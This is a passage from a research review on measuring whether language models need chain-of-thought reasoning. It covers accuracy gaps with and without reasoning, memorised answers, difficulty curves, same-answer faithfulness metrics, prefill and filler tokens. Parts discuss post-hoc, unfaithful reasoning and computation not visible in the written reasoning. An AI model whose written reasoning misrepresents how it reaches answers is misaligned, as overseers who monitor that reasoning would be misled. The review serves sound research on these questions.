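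A model given a plain question may still reason step by step, so using that question as the "without" condition may mean comparing one CoT with another. Compared with an explicit instruction to answer directly, step-by-step prompting raised average performance by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4.4% gain for GPT-4o-mini was not significant. Sprague and colleagues had found no gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, where it scored about 26% with and without CoT. The two teams used different versions of the question set and possibly of the model, but the contrast suggests that the earlier near-chance scores were partly due to the experimental set-up.

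For the three reasoning models in the Wharton report, the step-by-step prompt changed average performance by between −3.3% and +3.1%. These models have reasoning built in and probably reasoned before answering under either prompt, so the comparison measures the effect of asking for more reasoning and doesn't show whether they need to reason.

Meincke and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 repetitions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, this share fell by 17.2% with step-by-step prompting. The measure is strict, since a model that is right 96% of the time on a question has only about a 36% chance of being right 25 times in a row. Still, the added reasoning occasionally led the model to wrong answers on questions it could reliably answer without CoT.

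### When the prompt changes more than the reasoning

Whether a CoT prompt helps or hurts can depend on a model's training. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code-writing model. The base version had learned only to continue text and code, while the instruct version had further training in following instructions. The CoT condition added one comment to the problem telling the model to think step by step before implementing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the comment raised the base model's score from 9.8% to 23.2% and lowered the instruct model's from 64.6% to 49.4%.

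The harm didn't extend to larger models. The 7-billion-parameter instruct version lost 0.6 points and the 14-billion-parameter one gained 2.4, but neither change was significant. For the base versions, the gain grew with size, reaching 28.7 points at 14 billion parameters. Neither version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a similar model from another developer, showed a significant effect.

Part of the instruct model's loss came from a cap of 512 tokens on each output. The cap cut off 9.1% of its outputs before the code was complete with the CoT comment and 1.2% without it, and all of the cut-off outputs failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that this explains about a third of the loss. Among the outputs that fitted within the cap, the success rate still fell from about 67% without the comment to 52% with it.

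The base model's gain may not show that it needed to reason, because its outputs became shorter with the CoT comment, falling from 317 tokens to 253 on average. Other comments also raised its score. On the half of HumanEval that the team held out for testing, the base model scored 4.9% with no comment, 15.9% with the CoT comment and 22.0% with a comment asking for type hints, which label the kinds of data a function handles and don't involve reasoning about the problem. The simplest explanation is that any suitable comment prompted this model to write a complete function, so a 13-point gain from a CoT prompt can arise without any benefit from reasoning.

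The two conditions are also harder to separate on coding tasks, because writing a program takes many forward passes even without chain of thought. With no comment, the instruct model's outputs still averaged 227 tokens. A small gap on a coding benchmark therefore can't show that a model could produce the solution in one forward pass.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Some models have a setting that turns reasoning off, which lets experimenters compare accuracy with and without reasoning without relying on the model to follow an instruction. Independent tests of these models support parts of the 2024 pattern and contradict others.

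The largest departure is on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) includes a comparison of models with reasoning on and off, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-5's "off" condition was its minimal setting, which produced no reasoning tokens.

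| Model and test | Accuracy, off → on | Hallucinations, off → on |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |

The 50-point gain on FRAMES is striking because Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain in 2024 on MuSiQue, which also requires combining facts. But some of the gain probably came from the model answering more questions. If the hallucination figures are shares of all questions, GPT-5 with reasoning off answered 15% of the FRAMES questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 75%. With reasoning on, it declined only about 20%.

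Measuring accuracy only on the questions a model attempted separates answering more accurately from attempting more questions. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on attempted questions from about 45% to 74%, so it helped the model get facts right. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose only from 30% to 32%. Nearly all of its apparent gain came from attempting more questions, which isn't evidence that it needed reasoning to find the answers.

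Some sentiment analysis results also depart from the older pattern. According to *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning improved recognition of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons without worked examples, but the results on Amazon reviews were mixed. Neither task is symbolic, but choosing among many similar emotions may leave more room for reasoning to help than deciding how favourable a review is.

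By contrast, models now mostly succeed without reasoning on some symbolic tasks where a large gain from reasoning would have been expected in 2024. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters that a short program could do, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. On four tasks, Gemma4-31B scored near the maximum without reasoning and almost the same with it. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on palindromes.

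The older pattern still holds for many of the other tasks. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, algorithms, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but does little for simple factual questions. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Switching reasoning on changed accuracy by at most 2 points, although in the best case it raised the correlation between predicted and real answers from 0.504 to 0.590.

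*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. It reports that reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models on one benchmark but worse in every pairing on another. Each pairing compared two different models from the same series, so their training may account for some of the difference.

### One average for two kinds of question

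The type of task predicts the gap only roughly, partly because most benchmarks contain several types of question. Sprague and colleagues split the questions in MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. About 10% of questions met this condition, and the team reports that they accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from CoT.

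The share varied a great deal by model, from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B. Dividing each group's contribution by its share of the questions gives the approximate gain within the group:

| Model | Gain on all of MMLU | Gain with an equals sign | Gain without one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 23 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.5 | 31 | −1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 5 | 6 |

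GPT-4o gained only 4.2 points overall from chain of thought on MMLU, but it almost certainly needed to reason on many of the questions that involve equations. Those questions are too few to affect the average much. They are more common in MMLU Pro, where they make up about 44% of the total for GPT-4o, and the model's overall gain there was 17.7 points. The difference in gain between the two benchmarks reflects their mix of questions as well as their difficulty.

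The equals sign is a rough marker because it depends partly on what the model wrote. A problem is grouped with the questions without an equals sign if the model solves it in words, while an easy question can land in the other group because the model wrote a needless equation. The team found no feature that predicted when CoT would help on the questions without an equals sign.

Paired results avoid the need for a marker. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares the two modes on a task where models judge other models' responses, and reports the results question by question. The need for reasoning varied by category, which a single average would not show. In the ordinary chat category, the judges were right in both modes on 93.4% of the items. In the reasoning category, they were right only with reasoning on 16.6% and only without it on 1.7%. In a category of harder chat items,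 they were right only with reasoning on 22.5%, which is more than a quarter of the items they judged correctly with reasoning.

### Memorised answers

Models may remember some of a benchmark's answers from training, which raises direct accuracy and makes reasoning look optional. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and answers these correctly in both conditions. On the rest, its accuracy is *d* directly and *c* with CoT. Then

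gap = (1 − *m*)(*c* − *d*)

If a model's accuracy on new questions is 20% without CoT (*d*) and 80% with it (*c*), and it has memorised none of the benchmark, the gap is 60 points. If it has memorised 40% of the questions, it scores 52% without CoT and 88% with it, so the gap is only 36 points, even though the model needs reasoning just as much on new questions.

How much memorisation matters depends on the benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of leaked text for 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions. If models had memorised all of those and no others, the formula implies that a gap of 3.5 points would be about 4 on the remaining questions. Memorisation on that scale can't explain why the gaps on MMLU are small. But a second method flagged 72.5% of the same questions on average, and if models had memorised that many, the formula implies a gap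 of nearly 13 points on the rest.

Math benchmarks seem more exposed to contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports GSM8K contamination scores for four small models, the highest being 78.1% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. An older model, Pythia-1.4B, scored 1.3%. The signs of contamination disappeared on a version of GSM8K that kept the wording but redefined the arithmetic operators. The paper suggests that memorised answers may explain why its reasoning methods brought only modest gains on the original benchmark.

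Researchers test for memorised answers in several ways. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows the model only the first part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and checks whether it still produces the correct answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes math problems that models answered correctly with no written reasoning, changes some so that the right answer is different, and rewords others so that it stays the same. A model that relies on memory should tend to repeat the old answer to the changed questions and may fail on the reworded ones, while a model that computes the answer should get both right.

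Testing both conditions on altered questions shows the effect on the gap more directly. GSM8K-Hard, which replaces numbers in GSM8K questions with larger ones, allows a version of this test. Across the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested, average accuracy fell from 32% on GSM8K to 13% on GSM8K-Hard for direct answers, and from 84% to 43% with CoT. The gap shrank from 52 points to 31, but direct answers lost a larger share of their accuracy. When answering directly, the models missed at least 62% of the GSM8K questions they got right with CoT, and at least 70% of the GSM8K-Hard ones, so reasoning looks somewhat more necessary on the altered questions. Memory may be part of the reason, but the larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, and this comparison can't separate the two.

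Ghoshal and colleagues tested the models on 381 recent programming competition problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. The CoT comment raised the small base model's score from 2.4% to 5.8% and lowered the instruct model's from 14.4% to 11.8%, though the drop was not significant. The scores moved in the same directions on HumanEval, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain why the two versions responded differently. But the LiveCodeBench scores are too low to show much about how often either model needed to reason.

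Random strings offer stronger evidence because a model can't have memorised their answers. *SyntaxBench* reports the same pattern on random strings as on English text, with reasoning adding little or nothing on tasks where accuracy is near the maximum. The models could evidently carry out these operations on new inputs without reasoning, so they didn't need it for most of these questions.

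## Task difficulty, model size and the model that cannot do the task

A small accuracy gap means something different when a model gets nearly everything right, as on the character tasks in *SyntaxBench*, than when it gets nearly everything wrong, as UL2 did on GSM8K. Researchers can tell these cases apart by varying task difficulty or model size and observing how both accuracies change.

### Why the gap rises and then falls

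Suppose that each question has a difficulty *d*, and that a model's chance of answering correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(*d* − *a*))

where *a* is the model's ability. The chance is 50% when difficulty equals ability, approaches 100% on easier questions and approaches zero on harder ones. Take an invented model whose ability is 2 when it answers directly and 5 with CoT. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of its correct CoT answers that it must have missed when answering directly, which is 1 minus the ratio of the two accuracies.

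| Difficulty | Direct answer | With CoT | Gap (points) | Correct CoT answers missed directly |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 4.5 | at least 5% |
| 0 | 88.1% | 99.3% | 11.3 | at least 11% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 45.3 | at least 48% |
| 3.5 | 18.2% | 81.8% | 63.5 | at least 78% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 50.0% | 45.3 | at least 91% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 4.5 | at least 95% |

The accuracy gap between answering with and without CoT is 4.5 points for both the easiest and the hardest questions in the table. On almost all of the easiest questions, the model didn't need the reasoning. On the hardest, it usually fails with or without CoT, but nearly all of the few answers it gets right with CoT depend on it. The gap is small there because the model gets so few answers right even with CoT.

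The last column is hard to measure at high difficulty. Out of 200 questions at difficulty 8, the model would get about nine right with CoT and probably none or one without it. These counts are so small that a little lucky guessing would obscure them.

The accuracy gap is largest when the task's difficulty is midway between the model's ability without CoT and its ability with CoT. The maximum gap depends on how much CoT raises the model's ability. If the increase were 1 instead of 3, the gap would never exceed about 24 percentage points.

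A larger model is more capable both with and without CoT, which has the same effect in the formula as making every question easier. On a fixed test, the accuracy gap should therefore rise and then fall as models grow. This assumes that CoT helps small models as much as large ones, but UL2 gained almost nothing from it on GSM8K.

### Experiments that vary difficulty

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found this rise and fall in four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Five discs take at least 31 moves and eight take at least 255. The others involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

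Researchers at Apple compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's training in long reasoning. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models did as well or better without reasoning. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped, and it helped more as the puzzles grew. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with and without reasoning, though it did so at a larger size with reasoning.

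Even in the condition without reasoning, the model had to write many tokens, because the answer to these puzzles is a list of moves. A small gap on easy puzzles therefore shows that the model didn't need additional reasoning but, as on coding tasks, not that it could have answered in one forward pass.

A model's accuracy can also fall to near zero on long answers without any sudden loss of ability. Solving the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves. If a model made each move correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete the puzzle on only about 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it would almost never succeed. Some puzzles may also have no solution. The river puzzle used a boat for three people once there were more than three pairs. Six or more pairs cannot cross in that boat under the rules, so failure at those sizes is no evidence about a model's ability.

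The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty across tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training. They also found that reasoning helped more on the 2025 AIME, an American school math competition, than on the 2024 one. Models may have memorised answers to the older paper. Harder questions in 2025 could also explain the difference, although people scored higher on that paper.

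A model can still reason at length when its reasoning setting is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning on and 24% with it off, but its outputs averaged 11,394 tokens with reasoning on and 4,062 with it off. The 39-point gap is therefore between longer and shorter reasoning, and the model would probably have scored below 24% if it had answered immediately.

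ryan_greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested immediate answers on easy math problems and used the time a person would need as the measure of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly about half the time on problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes. The method comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and fits a curve like the one above to success rates, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The 3.5 minutes correspond to the direct ability of 2 in the invented example.

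This result covers only accuracy without CoT, so it doesn't give the gap between accuracy with and without CoT. It shows roughly where direct answers stop being reliable, which helps an experimenter choose questions hard enough to reveal a need for CoT. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, and ryan_greenblatt considers the estimates roughly reasonable.

The invented curve also rests on the assumption that reasoning never lowers accuracy. On *SyntaxBench*, with one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without reasoning and 81.9% with it. A model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 points from reasoning but lose far more, so the occasional mistakes that reasoning introduces can easily outweigh its benefits.

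Reasoning may also do harm on difficult tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler tests of theory of mind, and attributes the harm it found elsewhere to reasoning that collapses when a task is highly complex. A small or negative gap on hard questions may therefore reflect reasoning that went wrong, even where the model could do part of the task directly.

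### Model size and the same-answer rate

The best-known experiment on model size predates today's reasoning models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to act as assistants. The eight multiple-choice tests covered school science, algebra, logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and the completion of everyday texts.

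"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without CoT, and took a high same-answer rate as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. The rate predicted the results of earlier tests that truncated or altered the largest model's CoT well, and it required much less computation.

On seven of the eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. It had the lowest same-answer rate of any size on every test except AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning), so plotting the rate against size gave a V shape on the other six.

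According to Lanham and colleagues, the V is high on the right because larger models can often predict the answer without CoT. They suspect it is high on the left because smaller models could not yet make use of CoT. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from it on these tests. A model can therefore have a high same-answer rate either because it no longer needs reasoning or because it cannot benefit from it.

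The largest model's accuracies put limits on how often its answers could change:

| Test | Direct answer | With CoT |
|---|---:|---:|
| AQuA | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% |

If a model's accuracies with and without CoT are *p* and *q*, it must answer at least a fraction *p* + *q* − 1 of the questions correctly both times. On ARC-Easy, that is 0.96 + 0.96 − 1, or 92%. So the same-answer rate had to be high there, whatever part the CoT played in producing the answers.

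On AQuA, the CoT changed more than 60% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 15 points. The other changes were switches between wrong answers, or gains and losses that cancelled out. On LogiQA, accuracy rose by 1 point, yet cutting the CoT short affected the answers more than on any other test except AQuA. Someone who looked only at the difference in accuracy might conclude that the model's reasoning on LogiQA made almost no difference to its answers.

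The team also tested addition, where they could set the difficulty directly by having models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. In one sample, the largest model added eight numbers in pairs, wrote down 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then gave the total of 492. The same-answer rate rose with model size on every kind of sum, and at any size it was higher for easier sums.

These results fit the idea that models need less written work as tasks become easier for them. They also lack the left-hand side of the V. One reason may be that the team left out the two smallest models, which didn't reliably give a whole number as their answer. Another may be that the model had to write the answer itself instead of choosing a letter. Two wrong answers will rarely match on a long sum, though they often do on a multiple-choice question.

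Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models with a certain level of ability on a task, and no higher, seem to produce faithful CoTs. But their measurements showed only that models of middling ability changed their answers most.

### A favourite letter

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with the same eight tests on open models, because outsiders could not access the original ones. They used Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters; Google's FLAN-T5 models and the related FLAN-UL2; and Pythia at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

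The turning point was not at 13 billion parameters in every family. Llama 2's same-answer rates suggested one below 7 billion, and Pythia's rates fell to a minimum at 1 billion and then rose. But the Pythia models scored at about chance on these tests, so this pattern is very unlikely to reflect models becoming able to use CoT and then no longer needing it. On AQuA, the 70-million-parameter model gave the same answer with and without CoT 99.6% of the time, the 1-billion one 6.7% and the 2.8-billion one 25.6%. With CoT, these three models scored 25%, 19% and 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

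The smallest model gave the same answer so often because it nearly always chose the same letter. In the version of TruthfulQA the team used, a test of common misconceptions, the right answer was always "A", and the 70-million-parameter model scored 100% when it answered directly and 98.2% with CoT. Once the team shuffled the options, it scored 26.0% and 26.6%. The original scores alone would have suggested that the model did the task perfectly without reasoning, when in fact it could not do the task.

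To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question directly a second time with the options in a different order, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

corrected rate = same-answer rate / rate of choosing the same letter after shuffling

A model that always picks "A" has a corrected rate of 1/1, or 1. A model that guesses evenly among four options gives the same answer a quarter of the time and repeats its letter after shuffling a quarter of the time, so its corrected rate is also 1. A model that is always right has a same-answer rate of 1, but shuffling leaves the right option under its old letter a quarter of the time, so its corrected rate is 1/0.25, or 4. The corrected rate is therefore not a percentage, and its scale depends on the number of options.

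With this correction, the small Pythia models no longer scored high, and the V in the Pythia scores became much shallower. Llama 2's scores still rose with model size, which fits the original finding that larger models change their answers less.

The team also tried a simpler remedy. They gave the options in one order for the direct answer and another for the CoT answer, and counted how often the model chose the same option, whatever its letter. The accuracies in the table come from the original order.

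| Model and test | Accuracy, direct → with CoT | Same answer, original order | Same answer, different orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 70M, AQuA | 24.8% → 24.8% | 99.6% | 24.0% |
| Pythia 70M, ARC-Easy | 22.8% → 22.8% | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, AQuA | 26.0% → 35.4% | 39.4% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, ARC-Easy | 92.4% → 91.8% | 91.9% | 89.2% |

Pythia's rate fell to about what two unrelated guesses would give. Llama 2's rate on ARC-Easy barely changed, because the model was choosing by content. Bentham and colleagues prefer their main correction because this one changes both the CoT and the order of the answer choices, so a new answer might come from either.

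On AQuA, the two models had almost identical same-answer rates, 24.0% and 24.4%, but their accuracies differed. With the answer choices in different orders, CoT left Pythia's accuracy at 19%, about the level of guessing, and raised Llama 2's from 23% to 38%. A low same-answer rate can therefore mean either that a model relied on its reasoning or that it guessed both times.

Bentham and colleagues repeated the addition experiment only with Llama 2, because they couldn't reliably extract answers from the smaller models in the other families. They generated 2,000 sums with two-digit numbers and 2,000 with three-digit numbers. If the turning point depended on difficulty, it should have come at a smaller model size for the two-digit sums. The 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest same-answer rate for both kinds. But with only three sizes to compare, the experiment could easily have missed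 a shift, as they acknowledge.

### The link with accuracy

Before the correction, a model's same-answer rate had almost no linear relationship with its accuracy. R², the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit to the other explains, was 0.025. It was 0.74 after the correction, and 0.862 with different orders for the two conditions. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the metric oversimplifies faithfulness and may mostly measure accuracy.

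Some of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If a model is 90% accurate both with and without chain of thought, it must give the same answer on at least 80% of questions. The main correction also strengthens the relationship, because a model that chooses by content repeats its letter less often after the answer options are shuffled, which makes the denominator smaller and the corrected rate higher.

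The choice of tests also matters. With the options in their original order, CoT never raised Llama 2's accuracy by more than 10 points on any test except TruthfulQA. When the two accuracies are that close, a model that does well with CoT must also do well without it, and its answers will usually match. When the gap is large, a model can do well with CoT only by changing many of its answers. In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gained 66.9 points from CoT on GSM8K, so it must have changed at least that share of its answers. Its same-answer rate was at most about 33%, despite its high accuracy with CoT.

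The objection is still strong for faithfulness. Two sound ways of solving a problem lead to the same right answer, so a capable model will tend to give the same answer with and without CoT, even if it works through every step of the CoT it writes. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that one model's CoTs are less faithful than another's just because it is right more often. They add that if the more accurate model's CoTs also read like plausible human reasoning, the metric would imply that the model reasons differently from people wherever it does well. Lanham and colleagues themselves noted that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they could not independently observe how the model actually reasons.

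If the test is used to measure necessity instead, we should expect its results to be linked to accuracy, because as a model gets better at a task, it can do more of it without writing anything down. Giving the same right answer without CoT is good evidence that the model didn't need its CoT for that question.

Wrong answers make the metric an unreliable test of whether a model needs its reasoning. A model that favours one answer letter can reach its answer without reasoning, but only because it isn't solving the problem in either condition. If a model is guessing, a change in its answer between conditions doesn't show that it needs reasoning. Taking only the questions a model got right with CoT, and measuring how many it also got right without CoT, avoids most of this confusion.

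Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may have stored the information in its CoT steps in its weights during training, and could then use it to answer without writing the steps out. They propose locating the weights that hold each step's information, altering them, and checking whether this harms the model's direct answers more than random changes do. If the hypothesis is right, the CoT is optional for that model, and the same-answer rate correctly reflects this. But the CoT might also accurately describe the steps the model carries out internally, in which case it would be wrong to call it unfaithful.

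### Ruling out inability, ceilings and luck

An experimenter should check that the model can do the task, by confirming that its accuracy with CoT is clearly above chance, before taking a small gap as a sign that the reasoning is optional. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing will usually score between 19% and 31%, so a CoT score of 30% is not enough.

Guessing also shrinks the gap when the model does have some ability. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, which gives

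*s* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns a direct accuracy of 30% into (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 7%, and a CoT accuracy of 55% into 40%. The gap grows from 25 points to 33. The minimum share of correct CoT answers that the model missed when answering directly rises much more, from 45% to 83%.

The correction depends on guesses being spread evenly. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly more often than the formula predicts, and one that picks a particular letter too often may do better or worse depending on where the right answers are. Shuffling the options for every question removes the effect of letter bias but not of partial knowledge. Questions with many possible answers, like those Bürger and colleagues chose, avoid most of the problem.

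A direct score far below chance is a different warning sign. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% without CoT on classifying texts as positive or negative, where random guessing would score about 50%. Scores stayed very low under three increasingly strict direct prompts, and the paper concludes that the model really cannot answer without reasoning.

However, inability alone doesn't explain a score of 3% on a question with two answers, where guessing would get about 50%. Either the model systematically chose the wrong word, or most of its outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could use. The outputs need to be checked before the gap can count as evidence that the model needs CoT. Inability can explain the model's 2% on math without CoT, since a random guess at a number is almost always wrong.

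Direct accuracy also has to be low enough to leave room for improvement. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the judges were right in both modes on so many of the ordinary chat items that the gap between modes could not have exceeded 6.6 points. On the harder chat items, the gap was 18.6 points. The high accuracy in both modes is good evidence that the judges didn't need reasoning for most of the ordinary items, but it would have been a poor guide to whether they needed it for the harder ones.

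A test can have floor and ceiling effects even when both accuracies are near 50%. Suppose that, in the invented example, half the questions have difficulty −1 and the other half have difficulty 8. The model scores 47.8% directly and 52.3% with CoT. This small gap doesn't show that reasoning hardly matters, because half the questions are too easy to show a need for CoT and nearly all the others are too hard for the model either way. If the questions had difficulty 3.5, the gap would be 64 points.

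A test therefore needs questions at several levels of difficulty, and should report accuracy with and without chain of thought at each level. Difficulty should be measured by something other than the direct answers under study, such as the number of terms in a sum or the time a person needs to answer. If an experimenter defines the hard questions as those the model just got wrong without chain of thought, its direct accuracy on them is zero by definition. The model will have missed some of these by chance, so chain of thought will appear to help on questions that the model might also have got right on a second direct attempt.

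## Giving the direct answer a fair chance

A model may also miss a question because the experimenter prompted it poorly for a direct answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report that Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, got none of 1,000 problems right when it had to multiply two four-digit numbers at once with no examples. With ten solved examples in the prompt, it got 90.6% right, still without writing any reasoning. If the model scored 95% with chain of thought, say, the gap between that and its direct score would be 95 points without the examples and about 4 points with them, so the prompt would account for almost all of the larger gap.

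### Reasoning inside the answer, and answers in the wrong form

A model told to answer directly can still write out some reasoning, which narrows the gap between its accuracy with and without chain of thought. It can also give the right answer in the wrong format, which counts as an error and widens the gap.

Recent models often reason openly even when the prompt forbids it. Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to write out a row of counting numbers and then answer an arithmetic problem immediately. Opus 4.5 reasoned openly in about 60% of its outputs, and Opus 4.6 in about 90%. The team discarded those outputs, which made the test easier because models tend to break the rule on harder problems.

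A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model can directly answer 90% of 400 easy problems and 30% of 600 hard ones, for a true direct accuracy of 54%. It follows the instruction to answer directly on all the easy problems but writes out its reasoning on 500 of the hard ones. If the experimenter discards those 500 outputs, the measured accuracy is (360 + 30)/500, or 78%, which is 24 points too high. If the experimenter counts them as wrong, it is 390/1,000, or 39%, which is 15 points too low.

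The real effect was smaller for Opus 4.5. It scored 67.4% on the outputs left after discarding, and 57.0% once the team found a way to make it comply on nearly every problem. The team had no such fix for Opus 4.6, and notes in the paper that this bias could affect its apparent 30-point gain from counting numbers, from 61.7% to 91.7%. Judging by the error margins, the 61.7% comes from about 410 outputs and the 91.7% from about 80, so the two conditions probably covered quite different problems.

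For Opus 4.5, the team addressed this by prefilling the start of the model's reply with the word "Answer:". The model then reasoned openly in only about 0.3% of outputs. In their multiple-choice tests, Lanham and colleagues had prefilled more of the reply, up to the opening bracket before the answer letter, and then read off the probability the model gave each option. The model wrote nothing, so it could neither reason in its reply nor give an answer in the wrong form.

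Outsiders can use prefill with most commercial models only if the developer allows it, because the developer controls the interface. The interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not allow it when Baherwani and colleagues ran their tests. Without prefill, experimenters have to rely on instructions and any setting that turns reasoning off, and check the outputs for written-out reasoning.

Solved examples in the prompt help with format because each pairs a question with a bare answer, giving the model a form to copy. Adding ten examples raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 0.0% to 90.6%, too large a gain for ten examples to have taught it multiplication. It could evidently multiply already but did not show this without the examples.

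A small change can also undo what the examples achieve. When the team placed a list of animal names between each question and its answer, the same model gave very long outputs instead of short answers, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to about zero. A row of dots in the same place did no harm. The software that runs the model can also matter. The 90.6% came from a copy the team ran themselves, while a copy on a commercial service scored 99.3% on the same problems. On the arithmetic problems, the two copies scored 0.9% and 18.9%. An experimenter who runs the direct condition on one copy and the CoT condition on another could therefore create a gap of many points unrelated to reasoning.

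The last safeguard when scoring is to report the number of unreadable answers for each condition separately, along with the number of direct outputs that contain working. Unreadable answers can occur mostly in one condition, as they did for Sprague and colleagues on GSM8K. If 5% of direct answers are unreadable and the scoring program counts them as wrong, direct accuracy is between 0 and 5 points too low, and readers can judge whether the gap between conditions would remain after correcting for this.

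### Filler tokens

A model that answers immediately also does less computation than one that writes a CoT first, because the network processes every extra token. Some of the benefit of a CoT might come from this processing rather than from the words. Filler tokens test this by adding the processing without the words.

Dots didn't help in early experiments, either with LaMDA in 2022 or with the 175-billion-parameter model that Lanham and colleagues tested a year later. For each question, they replaced the CoT with strings of dots, from zero tokens to the length of the longest of 100 sampled CoTs, in steps of five. Accuracy didn't rise on any of their eight tests. It fell slightly with long strings on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science), perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

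Later models behave differently. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) traces the change through earlier work. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after special training on tasks that split into parallel parts. In 2025, Greenblatt reported that recent commercial models benefited from filler without such training. On questions that require chaining three facts, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

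Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on three synthetic tasks: the four-digit multiplication, arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. Each task had 1,000 problems, and every model answered the same ones with and without filler, so the comparison is paired, like one with and without CoT. The prompt for the main comparison contained ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between each question and its answer, both in the examples and in the problem to be solved. The sequence was always the same, so it couldn't carry information about any particular problem.

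The table gives a selection of the results. All the models in it allowed prefill.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler → filler | Multiplication, no filler → filler |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
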